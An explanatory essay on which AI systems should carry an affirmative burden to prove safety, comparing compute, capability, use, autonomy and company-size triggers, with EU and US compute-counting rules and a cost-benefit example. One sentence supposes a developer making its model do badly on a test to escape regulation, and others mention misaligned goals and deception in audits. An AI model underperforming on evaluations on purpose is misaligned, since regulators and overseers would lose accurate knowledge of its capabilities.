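# Which AI systems should have to be shown safe: compute, capability, use, autonomy and other triggers

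## What an affirmative safety burden is and what can trigger it

An affirmative safety burden is a duty on the developer or deployer of an AI system to produce evidence that the system's risks are below an accepted level. It reverses the more common arrangement, in which a company may build and sell a product until the state or an injured person shows that it is dangerous. Makers of drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors already carry burdens of this type. Officials can usually tell who owes the evidence in those industries, because they can recognize a drug or a reactor on sight. Most AI models pose no danger on the scale these proposals address, but a few may, and officials cannot tell which by looking. A law that imposes the burden therefore needs a trigger, meaning a fact about a model, a use or a company that makes the duty apply. Together, the triggers determine the law's coverage, which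 is the models, systems or companies subject to the duty. A bad trigger either burdens harmless systems or leaves out dangerous ones.

### Basic terms

A model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train a model by running large amounts of text, images or other data through it while an algorithm adjusts the weights, a little at a time, until the outputs improve. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this process takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, so 10^25 FLOP means ten million billion billion steps, however long the computers take.

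Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter, that adapts a finished model to some purpose. A model has open weights when its developer has published them, as Meta did with Llama 3.3, so that outsiders can freely copy and fine-tune it. A system is a model together with the software around it, such as filters, a chat window or a web connection. A company deploys a system when it makes the system available for real work, including work by its own staff.

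A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, unlike one that only reads X-rays. "Frontier model" loosely means one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, but exact definitions differ. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. A model above California's threshold therefore remains a frontier model under that law even after it has fallen too far behind newer models to meet the Brundage definition.

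### The proposal

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a regulator name the categories of risk that concern it and set a maximum acceptable probability for each. The developer would then have to show that its development and deployment practices keep each risk below that maximum. The paper's worked example is biological weapons, with a maximum of 1 in 100,000. It suggests the same maximum for loss of human control over AI, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens national security or democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. These figures are illustrative, and the paper gives no period for them. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would be a quite different requirement depending on whether it applied per year, per model or per company. The nuclear standard the paper cites as a precedent does specify a period, requiring a reactor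 design to show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years.

Regulators might consider evidence about a model's outputs (including its outputs under deliberate attack), its internal workings, or how it was trained. They might also consider the developer's information security, safety culture, and readiness for an emergency. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that some of this evidence did not yet exist in usable form. Research into model internals had, at the time, produced nothing that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety. In *Taking control*, an earlier proposal along the same lines, Miotti (2023) wrote that AI experts did not know how to show affirmative safety. If that is still even partly true, a strictly enforced burden could work as a ban on the systems it covers, which makes the choice of those systems more important.

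Engineers in other fields call the document that presents such evidence a safety case. *Safety Cases* (2024) adapts the method, which six British industries use, to advanced AI. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), describes a safety case as a structured argument that a product stays within maximum risk thresholds "set by the regulator". That is close to the burden Wasil and colleagues describe. Somebody must be able to judge the argument, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which also calls for an affirmative safety regime, says governments will have to build the capacity to evaluate companies' claims.

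A company can also accept such a burden voluntarily. Miotti complained that the first company safety policies treated a model as safe until tests showed it to be dangerous. By late 2025 Anthropic had partly moved away from this approach. For models past a stated level of ability at AI research, it promised an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risk from models pursuing misaligned goals to acceptable levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that the policy does not define "acceptable levels", so nobody outside the company can tell whether it has kept its promise.

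### What "high-risk" means in the proposal

Wasil and colleagues would impose the burden only on "high-risk" AI, which they define in a footnote as highly capable systems that present societal-scale risks. They use "advanced", "high-consequence" and "high-risk" more or less interchangeably. The definition covers powerful general-purpose systems, certain frontier models and the "dual-use foundation models" of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which are models that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for example by making a biological weapon much easier to acquire. Elsewhere the paper excludes smaller and lower-impact systems, and its conclusion mentions high-risk systems in "sensitive domains", which makes where a system is used relevant as well as how powerful it is.

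Beyond that, the paper gives no compute figure, capability test or procedure for deciding whether a given model is covered. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) reports that Biden's order used a figure of 10^26 FLOP. Wasil and colleagues borrowed the order's description of dangerous models but not this figure.

This definition is reasonable for a paper about what good evidence looks like, but it is too close to circular for a law. It defines a high-risk system as one that presents societal-scale risk, but the developer's evidence is supposed to establish how much risk the system presents. Somebody has to make a rough judgment before that evidence exists, which in practice means using a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for risk.

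Miotti did name a trigger based on training compute. Under that plan, a company could train a model above a "danger threshold" of compute only with affirmative evidence of safety. Above a higher "moratorium threshold", initially 10^24 FLOP, only a new multinational institution could train one. Miotti gave no figure for the danger threshold, which is the one that would have triggered the burden.

### What the law regulates, what switches the duty on, what the company must do

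Debates about coverage often conflate these three questions, but they are separate in American banking law. The regulated object is a bank, the trigger is $250 billion or more in total consolidated assets, and the duty is to submit to closer scrutiny by the Federal Reserve. *The California Report*, which uses this example, defines a threshold as a simple rule that compares a quantity with a set value and puts whoever exceeds it under more scrutiny.

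In AI, the object may be a model, a system built on it, a particular use, or a company, and the trigger need not concern the same object as the duty. For example, SB 53's compute threshold applies to a model, but the duties fall on the company that trained it. The law also has a revenue test of $500 million a year, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that this test appears only in the definition of a "large frontier developer". A smaller company with a model over the compute threshold is still a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar combination for audits, in which a model's capability determines which developers count as frontier, and the auditor then examines the whole organization, including its security, decision-making and the models it uses only in-house. They reason that harm can arise even when the company never offers a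 model to outsiders.

Choosing a trigger also leaves open what duty it imposes. Training compute would have triggered a prohibition under Miotti's plan, it triggers testing and risk reduction in the EU, and it triggered a report to the government under Biden's order. Someone who thinks 10^26 FLOP is a poor sign of danger could consistently accept it as grounds for requiring a report but not for withholding a license.

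### From notification to approval

The lightest duty is notification, which requires the developer to tell the government that a model exists, or soon will, and to supply some facts about it. When *Certified Safe* appeared in August 2024, the reporting rules in Biden's order were the only such measure in the United States, and no existing model was large enough to fall under them.

Published safety frameworks come next. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026 and found four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the model's risks, and take steps to reduce them. These duties overlap with the affirmative burden but omit its central element, a risk ceiling set by the regulator, as Wasil and colleagues propose. Instead, the company sets and explains its own risk thresholds.

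Third-party audits add an outside check, and Illinois has made them mandatory. Legislators in California and New York removed outside-evaluation requirements from their bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. How much an audit can establish depends on the auditor's access. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, from audits that rely heavily on what the company provides to audits that could rule out significant deception, and judge the top two not yet feasible. Even a perfect audit shows only that a company meets a given standard, which doesn't establish that the system is acceptably safe unless the standard includes a maximum level of risk.

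The most demanding form of safety burden is approval regulation, which *Certified Safe* defines as a scheme in which a firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has agreed on the basis of experiments that demonstrate its safety. The paper's plan for AI is modeled on aircraft certification. A developer planning a training run above a large compute threshold would first need authorization to train. During training, the regulator would list requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results and set the conditions of use. *Certified Safe* lists several major difficulties with the plan, including that a compute threshold may do a bad job of filtering out safe models.

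*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) distinguished a license to deploy a model from a license to develop one. It argued that a deployment license alone might not be enough, because thieves can steal a model before its release and some companies may never release theirs widely. It also argued that licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities and might be excessive for the systems of 2023.

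US federal law does not yet require this kind of approval for frontier models. Among the bills before Congress in December 2026, the MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block any that seem unacceptably dangerous. Meanwhile, the executive branch has been doing something similar informally. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, described a possible order that would allow models with significant security implications to be released only "after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June set up a voluntary review. Yet OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 launch to a preview at the government's request, and released it widely only after the administration gave what Axios called a green light. The Center for American Progress considers this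 de facto government approval. Five Democratic senators complained that the standards for judging a model's risk were opaque, in a letter that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office published as *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). If the standards are opaque, developers may face a safety burden without knowing what triggers it.

Most triggers now in law impose lighter duties, so their record is only indirect evidence about how triggers would work under a full affirmative burden. CSIS found that the heaviest state proposals failed and that the ones close to existing industry practice passed. Some of the record should carry over, since a compute threshold that misses a dangerous model under a publication rule would also miss it under a licensing rule. Developers' responses to the threshold may not carry over. A developer has little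 reason to redesign a training run to avoid publishing a document it would probably have written anyway, but much more reason if crossing the threshold means a long wait and a possible refusal. Legislators may also have tolerated crude triggers because the duties attached to them were light.

### The candidate triggers

A training-compute trigger covers a model once the number of calculations used to train it passes a set total. A capability trigger covers a model when tests find a stated level of dangerous ability, such as useful help with a biological weapon. A deployment-domain trigger depends on the field in which people use a system, such as hiring or health care, and sometimes on the number of users. An autonomy trigger depends on how much a system does without human direction or approval. A developer-size trigger depends on the size of the company, most often measured by revenue or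 spending.

*The California Report* sorts thresholds into much the same families, by developer, cost, model and impact, but has no separate heading for autonomy. By default, it recommends choosing the trigger that fits the rule's purpose. For an affirmative safety burden, that would seem to favor the most direct measures of danger, which are capability and actual impact. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but it can test capabilities only once there is a model to test, and it can observe impact only after release. A legislature that wants evidence of safety before training begins therefore has to base the duty on the few facts available by then, chiefly planned compute and company size, which are among the least direct signs of danger.

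## Covering too much and covering too little

Any trigger that relies on a proxy will be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. It will cover some things its makers had no reason to regulate and miss some things they meant to cover.

Many technology laws have covered too much or too little. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a 2011 Nevada law that imposed demanding rules on self-driving cars. Legislators defined these cars so loosely that the law technically covered any new car with automatic collision avoidance, and they had to repeal and replace it. Congress made the opposite mistake in 1992, when it required royalties on devices that make digital copies of music but excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. When the record industry later sued the maker of an early MP3 player under this law, a federal appeals court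 held that the law did not apply, while acknowledging that its ruling would gut the statute.

### Rules and standards

Legal scholars treat such mistakes as a drawback of writing law as rules instead of standards. Under a rule, or bright line, officials act on some easily checked fact, such as whether a car is going faster than 55 miles per hour. Under a standard, such as "drive safely", someone has to judge each case against the goal itself. The speed limit forbids some drivers from going 60 when they could do so safely and allows others to go 50 when that is dangerous, but everybody knows what it requires and the police can enforce it easily.

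Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, traces this argument to the nineteenth-century jurist Rudolf von Ihering. Rules give people enough certainty to plan around the law, and they leave officials less room for corruption or political bias, but they are imprecise. Kennedy's example is a law that denies legal capacity to everyone under 21, on the theory that immature people lack free will. The law denies capacity to some mature 20-year-olds and grants it to some immature 22-year-olds. Lawmakers accept this when they expect even more arbitrary results from officials deciding, person by person, who has free will.

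Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, separates three qualities that people often lump together as precision. A rule is transparent if its words mean the same thing to everyone, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if its results match the policy's aim. Diver then compares three rules for when airline pilots must retire. "No flying after 60" is transparent, but it grounds many pilots who are still safe. "No pilot may pose an unreasonable risk of an accident" seems to match the aim, but people will interpret it in widely different ways. A set of tables combining factors such as age, experience, blood pressure and eyesight might be objective and accurate, but it would be laborious to use. Exempting healthy pilots from the age limit doesn't avoid these problems, because someone then has to define "healthy".

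All three versions have counterparts in AI. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP works like a retirement age, and the "high-risk" category that Wasil and colleagues propose works like the unreasonable-risk standard. A set of capability tests, each with its own pass mark, would resemble the tables. Diver adds that a standard may fit no better than a rule in practice, because vague wording tends to lead officials and companies to misapply it.

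Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or agency decides what a standard requires afterward. Rules therefore take more work to write, and standards take more work to follow and enforce, so a rule is the better choice when the same situation comes up often. Kaplow treats simplicity as a separate matter. Rules can be complicated, as Diver's tables are, so a poor fit is a fault of simple laws more than of rules in general.

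Few companies train frontier models, which is a reason to prefer a standard to a rule. But a standard such as "societal-scale risk" can serve as a trigger only if an agency applies it to particular models in advance. An affirmative burden is meant to produce evidence before any harm occurs, so it would be too late for a court to interpret the phrase after a disaster.

Diver also observes that agencies write less transparent tests for granting licenses than for prohibiting conduct. Granting a license requires a prediction about something complicated, and simple rules are a poor basis for such predictions. This reasoning supports flexibility when officials decide whether to grant a license, not in the trigger that determines which AI companies need one. Companies must first judge for themselves whether they need a license, so a clear line is more valuable there. The same law can use a fixed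 line to determine who must apply and a flexible test to decide which applicants pass.

### Six tests for a trigger

Arnold and Bernardo (2025) propose four useful tests, which ask whether a trigger tracks risk, resists circumvention, is clear, and is flexible. Their *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* is, despite its title, a set of comments on the draft of *The California Report*. Two more tests, which overlap with considerations in that draft, are whether anyone can establish the triggering fact before harm is possible and how much it costs to measure.

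A trigger tracks risk if what it measures rises and falls with the danger the law targets. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes training compute as a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and warns that nested proxies are especially likely to diverge from a law's purpose. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, nevertheless consider compute the most suitable measure at present for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a closer look. The AI developer Cohere is more skeptical, citing growing evidence in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk.

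Some thresholds are easier than others for a company to get under without making its product safer. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions there as the A800 and H800. The department took a year to restrict those too. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that if companies again redesigned a chip to get under the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

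A clear trigger lets a company predict whether the law will cover it. If the scope is uncertain, some companies will be cautious and do more than the law requires, and others will break it unintentionally. The public then pays for the extra litigation and gets less protection.

A flexible trigger stays accurate as technology changes, either because it adjusts by itself or because officials can easily revise it. Arnold and Bernardo expect thresholds to become inaccurate by default, possibly covering too much and too little at the same time. Brundage and colleagues use a definition of a frontier model that adjusts by itself as the best models improve. This makes the definition less clear, because a developer's status depends on what its competitors have built.

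The type of harm determines how early officials need to know whether a model is covered. A test just before release may be early enough to prevent misuse by the public, but it is too late to prevent earlier theft of the model or damage from in-house use.

Measurement can take more work than expected, because someone has to measure every model that might exceed the threshold, including all the harmless ones, to find the few that do. If only the developer can produce a figure, an outsider also needs to check it, since the developer may benefit from an error.

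These tests conflict much as Diver's three qualities do. Risk itself would be the ideal trigger if tracking risk were all that mattered, but risk is even harder to measure than capability.

### A worked example

Imagine 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous. Trigger A covers 20 models and catches 4 of the 5. Trigger B covers 8 and catches 3. A therefore covers 16 harmless models and misses 1 dangerous one, while B covers 5 harmless models and misses 2. Suppose that each covered model imposes a burden *b* on society in testing, paperwork and delay, and that catching a dangerous model averts an amount of harm *h*.

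The net benefit of A is 4*h* − 20*b*, and the net benefit of B is 3*h* − 8*b*. A is better when

4*h* − 20*b* > 3*h* − 8*b*, which simplifies to *h* > 12*b*.

The 12 is the number of additional models A has to cover in order to catch one more dangerous one. The same arithmetic shows when it would be better to have no duty at all, or to cover all 100 models:

| Harm averted per dangerous model caught (*h*) | Best choice |
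|---|---|
| Below about 2.7*b* | No duty |
| About 2.7*b* to 12*b* | Trigger B |
| 12*b* to 80*b* | Trigger A |
| Above 80*b* | Cover all 100 models |

A heavier duty raises *b*. If the duty costs $50,000 per model, A is better once *h* passes $600,000, but if it costs $50 million, *h* has to pass $600 million. Heavier duties therefore favor narrower coverage, unless they also avert proportionately more harm. Food regulation follows this pattern. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that in most countries a food business only has to register, but some categories, including companies that process animal products, need a license.

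*h* is larger when a model could cause a catastrophe. If a dangerous model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and an approval process costing $50 million per model would halve that chance, then *h* is $500 million, or 10 times *b*, and B is better. Doubling the initial chance of disaster to 1 in 500 raises *h* to $1 billion, or 20 times *b*, which makes A better.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

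Nobody can currently tell a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster from a 1 in 500 chance, though the choice of trigger depends on that difference. Nobody knows how many of the 100 models are dangerous, either. Officials can count the models a trigger covers and estimate what compliance costs, but they may not learn what it missed until something goes wrong. They will therefore mostly see evidence that the trigger covers too much.

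Catching more models may also not avert proportionally more harm. Someone who wants help making a biological weapon needs only one capable model, so if B catches three such models and the two it misses are freely available, it may avert almost no harm. For accidents, each model caught is more likely to reduce harm even if others are missed.

Adding up costs and benefits also hides who bears them. Developers and their customers pay for over-inclusion, while anyone may suffer from under-inclusion. Kolt (2024), in the *Washington University Law Review*, argues that organizations building AI are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harms it causes. Developers therefore have much more reason to complain about wide coverage than about narrow coverage.

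The history of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, is at least consistent with this. The May 2024 draft covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and any model trained with enough compute to be reasonably expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much. The second clause guarded against covering too few models as training became more efficient. After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped that clause and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, which guarded against covering too many models as compute became cheaper.

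The example also assumes that the 100 models stay the same whichever trigger the law adopts. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, notes that simple legal commands invite schemes to get around them. If the developers of two of the four dangerous models caught by A redesign them to avoid the trigger, A covers 18 models and catches 2 dangerous ones, which makes it worse than B whatever the value of *h*. *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance*, an article in Tech Policy Press, warns that a compute trigger may push companies toward more efficient but less transparent models, or toward countries with weaker laws. But avoidance can also serve the law's purpose, as when a company removes a dangerous ability from its model to stay below a capability threshold.

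Finally, the model may be the wrong thing to regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) that regulating models or uses may often fail to address the most distinctive risks of frontier development, and that the law should focus on the large companies doing it.

### Which way to err

Behrens and Özcan argue that advanced AI could cause large-scale, irreversible harm that is hard to predict, and that it therefore needs strict risk thresholds like those for nuclear power or aviation. Their argument is more about strictness than breadth, but it also supports wide coverage. Officials cannot reliably sort models in advance if harm is hard to predict, and leaving out a dangerous model is a mistake they cannot correct if the harm is irreversible. They can more easily correct the mistake of covering too many models. Arnold and Bernardo suggest, for example, that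 a law might exempt a model after months of use in which it has not materially contributed to the risk in question. Miotti's plan favored much wider coverage, since even the higher of its two thresholds was a hundredth of the figure California later adopted.

On the other side, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, accepts that under-inclusion leaves risky systems unregulated but wants the frontier category limited to "the relatively small number of models whose capabilities warrant exceptional regulation". Cohere's doubts about compute also support narrow coverage, because widening a trigger that tracks risk poorly mostly adds harmless models. Narrow coverage can also be safer. An agency with enough experts to examine 8 safety cases properly may only skim 20, in which case *h* falls as coverage grows. *b* includes delay as well as paperwork, and delaying a model that would have helped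 doctors or researchers can also lead to deaths.

The case for covering too many models rather than too few is much stronger for light duties than for heavy ones. The model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster has an expected loss of $1 billion. If notifying the government costs $50,000 and averts just 1% of that loss, *h* is $10 million, or 200 times *b*, and the law should cover all 100 models. Approval at $50 million per model averts 50 times as much harm but costs 1,000 times as much, so with the same estimate of the danger, the law should require it only for the 8 models under trigger B.

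## Training compute as a trigger

Most laws on frontier AI use training compute as their main trigger, partly because developers can calculate it from facts they already have. The two common methods are based on the model's design and on the chips used to train it.

### Estimating the number

For a large language model of the simplest kind, training compute *C* is roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of parameters, which are mostly the model's weights, and *D* is the number of training tokens, the words and pieces of words that the developer runs through it. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the algorithm works out how to adjust the weights, which is where the 6 comes from. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

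6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well below the 10^26 that is common in the United States.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) recommend this shortcut only for certain "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token. If the model above used 40 billion of its 400 billion, its training compute would be about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold. Repeated data counts each time it is used, so in one of the Commission's examples, 61 billion tokens used 164 times count as about 10 trillion.

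The other method multiplies four numbers:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

*N* is the number of chips, *L* is the number of seconds they ran, *H* is the most operations a chip can perform per second, and *U* is utilization, the share of that maximum the chips achieved. An Nvidia H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilization, 16,000 of them would take about 66 days to train the 400-billion-parameter model. Utilization is usually the least certain of the four. If it were 50%, the same chips running for the same time would have performed 4.5 × 10^25 operations.

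Developers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A model reported at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP is above the EU threshold even with a 30% error, but one reported at between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could be on either side.

### What goes into the total

The formula 6*PD* describes one long training run, called pre-training, but developers also use a lot of compute before and after it. For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission generally counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. A lower EU threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps identify general-purpose models, includes only the operations that went directly into adjusting the weights.

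Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. A developer that trains on non-public synthetic data has to count the compute it spent generating that data, including samples it discarded. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It doesn't count the compute behind public synthetic data, since it may be unable to tell that data from other public data. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that this requirement should be removed because nobody can isolate the compute behind the part of a dataset that ends up in training. Counting all 100 samples partly answers this objection, because the developer doesn't have to isolate the compute for the 10 it used. But the guidelines also exempt failed experiments in generating data, so the developer still has to record which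 experiments contributed to the final model.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the algorithm adjusts its weights to favor the attempts that succeed. The guidelines don't list reinforcement learning separately, but the compute it uses counts as training compute because it changes the weights. The attempts resemble private synthetic data, and if they are treated as such, the compute used to generate them counts too, even for the failed ones. The compute used to train a second model to grade the attempts doesn't count.

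Most abandoned training runs don't count toward the total. The guidelines exclude runs that improved the final model only through what staff learned from them, such as a better technique. But if the developer uses an abandoned model's weights as a starting point, it has to count the compute that produced them. The same applies to merged models. Averaging the weights of two separately trained models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each produces a model that counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold, although the averaging itself takes almost no compute. Safety testing doesn't count, and neither does the compute used to train a larger model whose outputs a smaller one learns to imitate.

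Later fine-tuning by the same developer adds to the total, because the Commission treats everything the developer does after the start of pre-training as work on the same model. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, 1 × 10^24 on private synthetic data and 1.5 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold.

Heim and Koessler would count only the 8 × 10^24. They argue that the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1%, and that measuring every fine-tuned version would be impractical. The 1% estimate dates from 2024, and they also report that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that the EU threshold might miss the real source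 of capability in reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, unless officials read "cumulative" training compute very broadly. The Commission has since read it fairly broadly, but still excludes the compute a model uses when it runs. California's SB 53 also counts the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### When a company modifies someone else's model

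Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the new version's legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that would be more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the original carried systemic risk, the law presumes that the new version does too, and the modifier has to notify the Commission and take on the same safety duties. The modifier's ordinary documentation only has to cover its changes. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as exceptional for a company to become a provider this way.

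Often the modifier won't know how much compute the original model took. If it can't estimate the figure either, the guidelines use a third of the relevant EU threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. Under this fallback, a company fine-tuning the 400-billion-parameter model would become a provider at little more than a quarter of the compute required if the original developer had disclosed its figure.

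The one-third rule also leaves a gap. If a company uses 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify someone else's 8 × 10^24 FLOP model, the resulting model took more than 10^25 FLOP in total to train, but the modification used only 31% as much compute as the original, so the company does not count as a provider. The Commission could still intervene, because the one-third figure is only an indicator of whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

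Other proposals set different thresholds for fine-tuning. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found that fine-tuning measurably improves a language model, by about 2%, once it reaches 14.4% of the original training compute. They proposed that US rules add fine-tuning compute to a model's total once it passes 15% of the original. This would capture much smaller changes than the Commission's rule, but it would determine a model's total training compute rather than who is responsible for the model.

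### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler give four main reasons for using training compute to pick out models for a closer look: it correlates with capability, developers know it before training, they cannot easily fake it, and a threshold based on it spares small companies. They do not claim that compute measures how dangerous those models are.

Sara Hooker, who then ran Cohere's research lab, criticized compute thresholds the same year in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), Hooker holds that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, that more compute does not always bring more risk, and that capability also depends on how people use a model.

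This is mainly an objection to the first premise, which Heim and Koessler break into three links. More compute tends to reduce a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts its data. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on real tasks. More capable models tend to pose more risk, since people can misuse them for worse purposes and will rely on them more. All three links are imperfect. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

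Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, but reply that Hooker overlooks the threshold's purpose as a first filter. If later tests decide what a developer must do, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold bears little more than the cost of those tests. This is a good answer to the worry that the threshold covers too many models, but a weaker answer to the worry that it covers too few, because a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the later tests. The strength of Hooker's objection therefore depends on how dangerous models below the threshold can be.

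The second premise is easier to defend. Large training runs use thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars, so companies plan them carefully, and the European Commission expects developers to estimate their cumulative total before pre-training begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. Hooker's objection still partly applies, since a developer may know its compute in advance without knowing what the model will be able to do. It may not know its final compute either, if it hasn't decided how much reinforcement learning to do. Heim and Koessler avoid this second problem by counting only pre-training, but that leaves out the compute used afterward. The Commission includes it, so developers have to keep a running total and may cross the threshold long after their first estimate.

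Heim and Koessler give two reasons for the third premise, that compute is hard to fake. A developer could make its model do badly on a test to escape regulation, but with a given design and training method, it cannot cut compute without making the model less capable. Outsiders can also check compute, since a cloud company can see how much a customer has used without seeing the model or its data.

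Against the first point, Pistillo and Villalobos quote Hooker's complaint that thresholds ignore many techniques that greatly improve performance without adding to training compute. Heim and Koessler regard more efficient training as natural progress, not evasion. That distinction matters when deciding whether a company has done something wrong, but either way the model falls below the threshold and the regulator misses it. The second point describes a possibility more than current practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the regimes it examines rely on developers' self-reported figures, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them. A company that trains in its own data centers also has no cloud provider that could confirm its figures.

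The fourth premise depends on the cost of training. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for the main training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26. These figures look low, because at their assumed H100 price of $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic, the 400-billion-parameter model would cost about $45 million at 40% utilization, while their estimates imply $25 million. Either way, a university group or a young start-up is unlikely to cross the threshold by accident, although falling chip prices will gradually bring in smaller companies.

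A compute threshold spares small developers, which is partly a defect if Hooker is right that small models can be dangerous. Heim and Koessler reply that other laws deal with some of the risk from low-compute models. They also want most AI rules, including those on privacy, copyright and discrimination in hiring, to have no compute threshold.

They conclude that compute, as a crude measure, should trigger only cheap and reversible requirements, and that more expensive or irreversible ones need a better measure. They point to similar filters elsewhere. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does. The EU requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users there.

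On this view, crossing a compute threshold should trigger a notification requirement and a set of tests, and the test results should determine whether the developer owes a full safety case. This works for permission to release a model but less well for permission to train one, because there is not yet a model to test. Heim and Koessler would allow some precautions on the basis of compute alone, such as strong security during training, if the developer can drop any that prove unnecessary. Refusing permission to train would be a much heavier measure, and their argument does not support basing it on compute alone.

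### Lower thresholds for biological models

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA sequences. Companies above either threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of tests for dangerous behavior. The order also told the Commerce Secretary to write fuller technical criteria, and the two thresholds applied in the meantime. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the order left unclear whether fine-tuning counted. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

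A specialized model can become very good at one dangerous task without much training compute. By the 6*PD* formula, training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion DNA letters would take 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a three-hundredth of what the 400-billion-parameter model takes. The smaller model might still be a powerful tool for designing genetic sequences. A separate threshold for biological models partly answers Hooker's objection, since compute is probably a better guide for comparing these models with each other than with chatbots.

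The word "primarily" is a problem, though, because a general model could be trained on the same 2 trillion DNA letters and escape the biological threshold. If its training data totaled 15 trillion tokens, the DNA would make up only 13% of it. Yet a model trained entirely on crop genes would be covered. A threshold based on the amount of data from dangerous viruses and bacteria would match the risk more closely, but officials would have to inspect the data.

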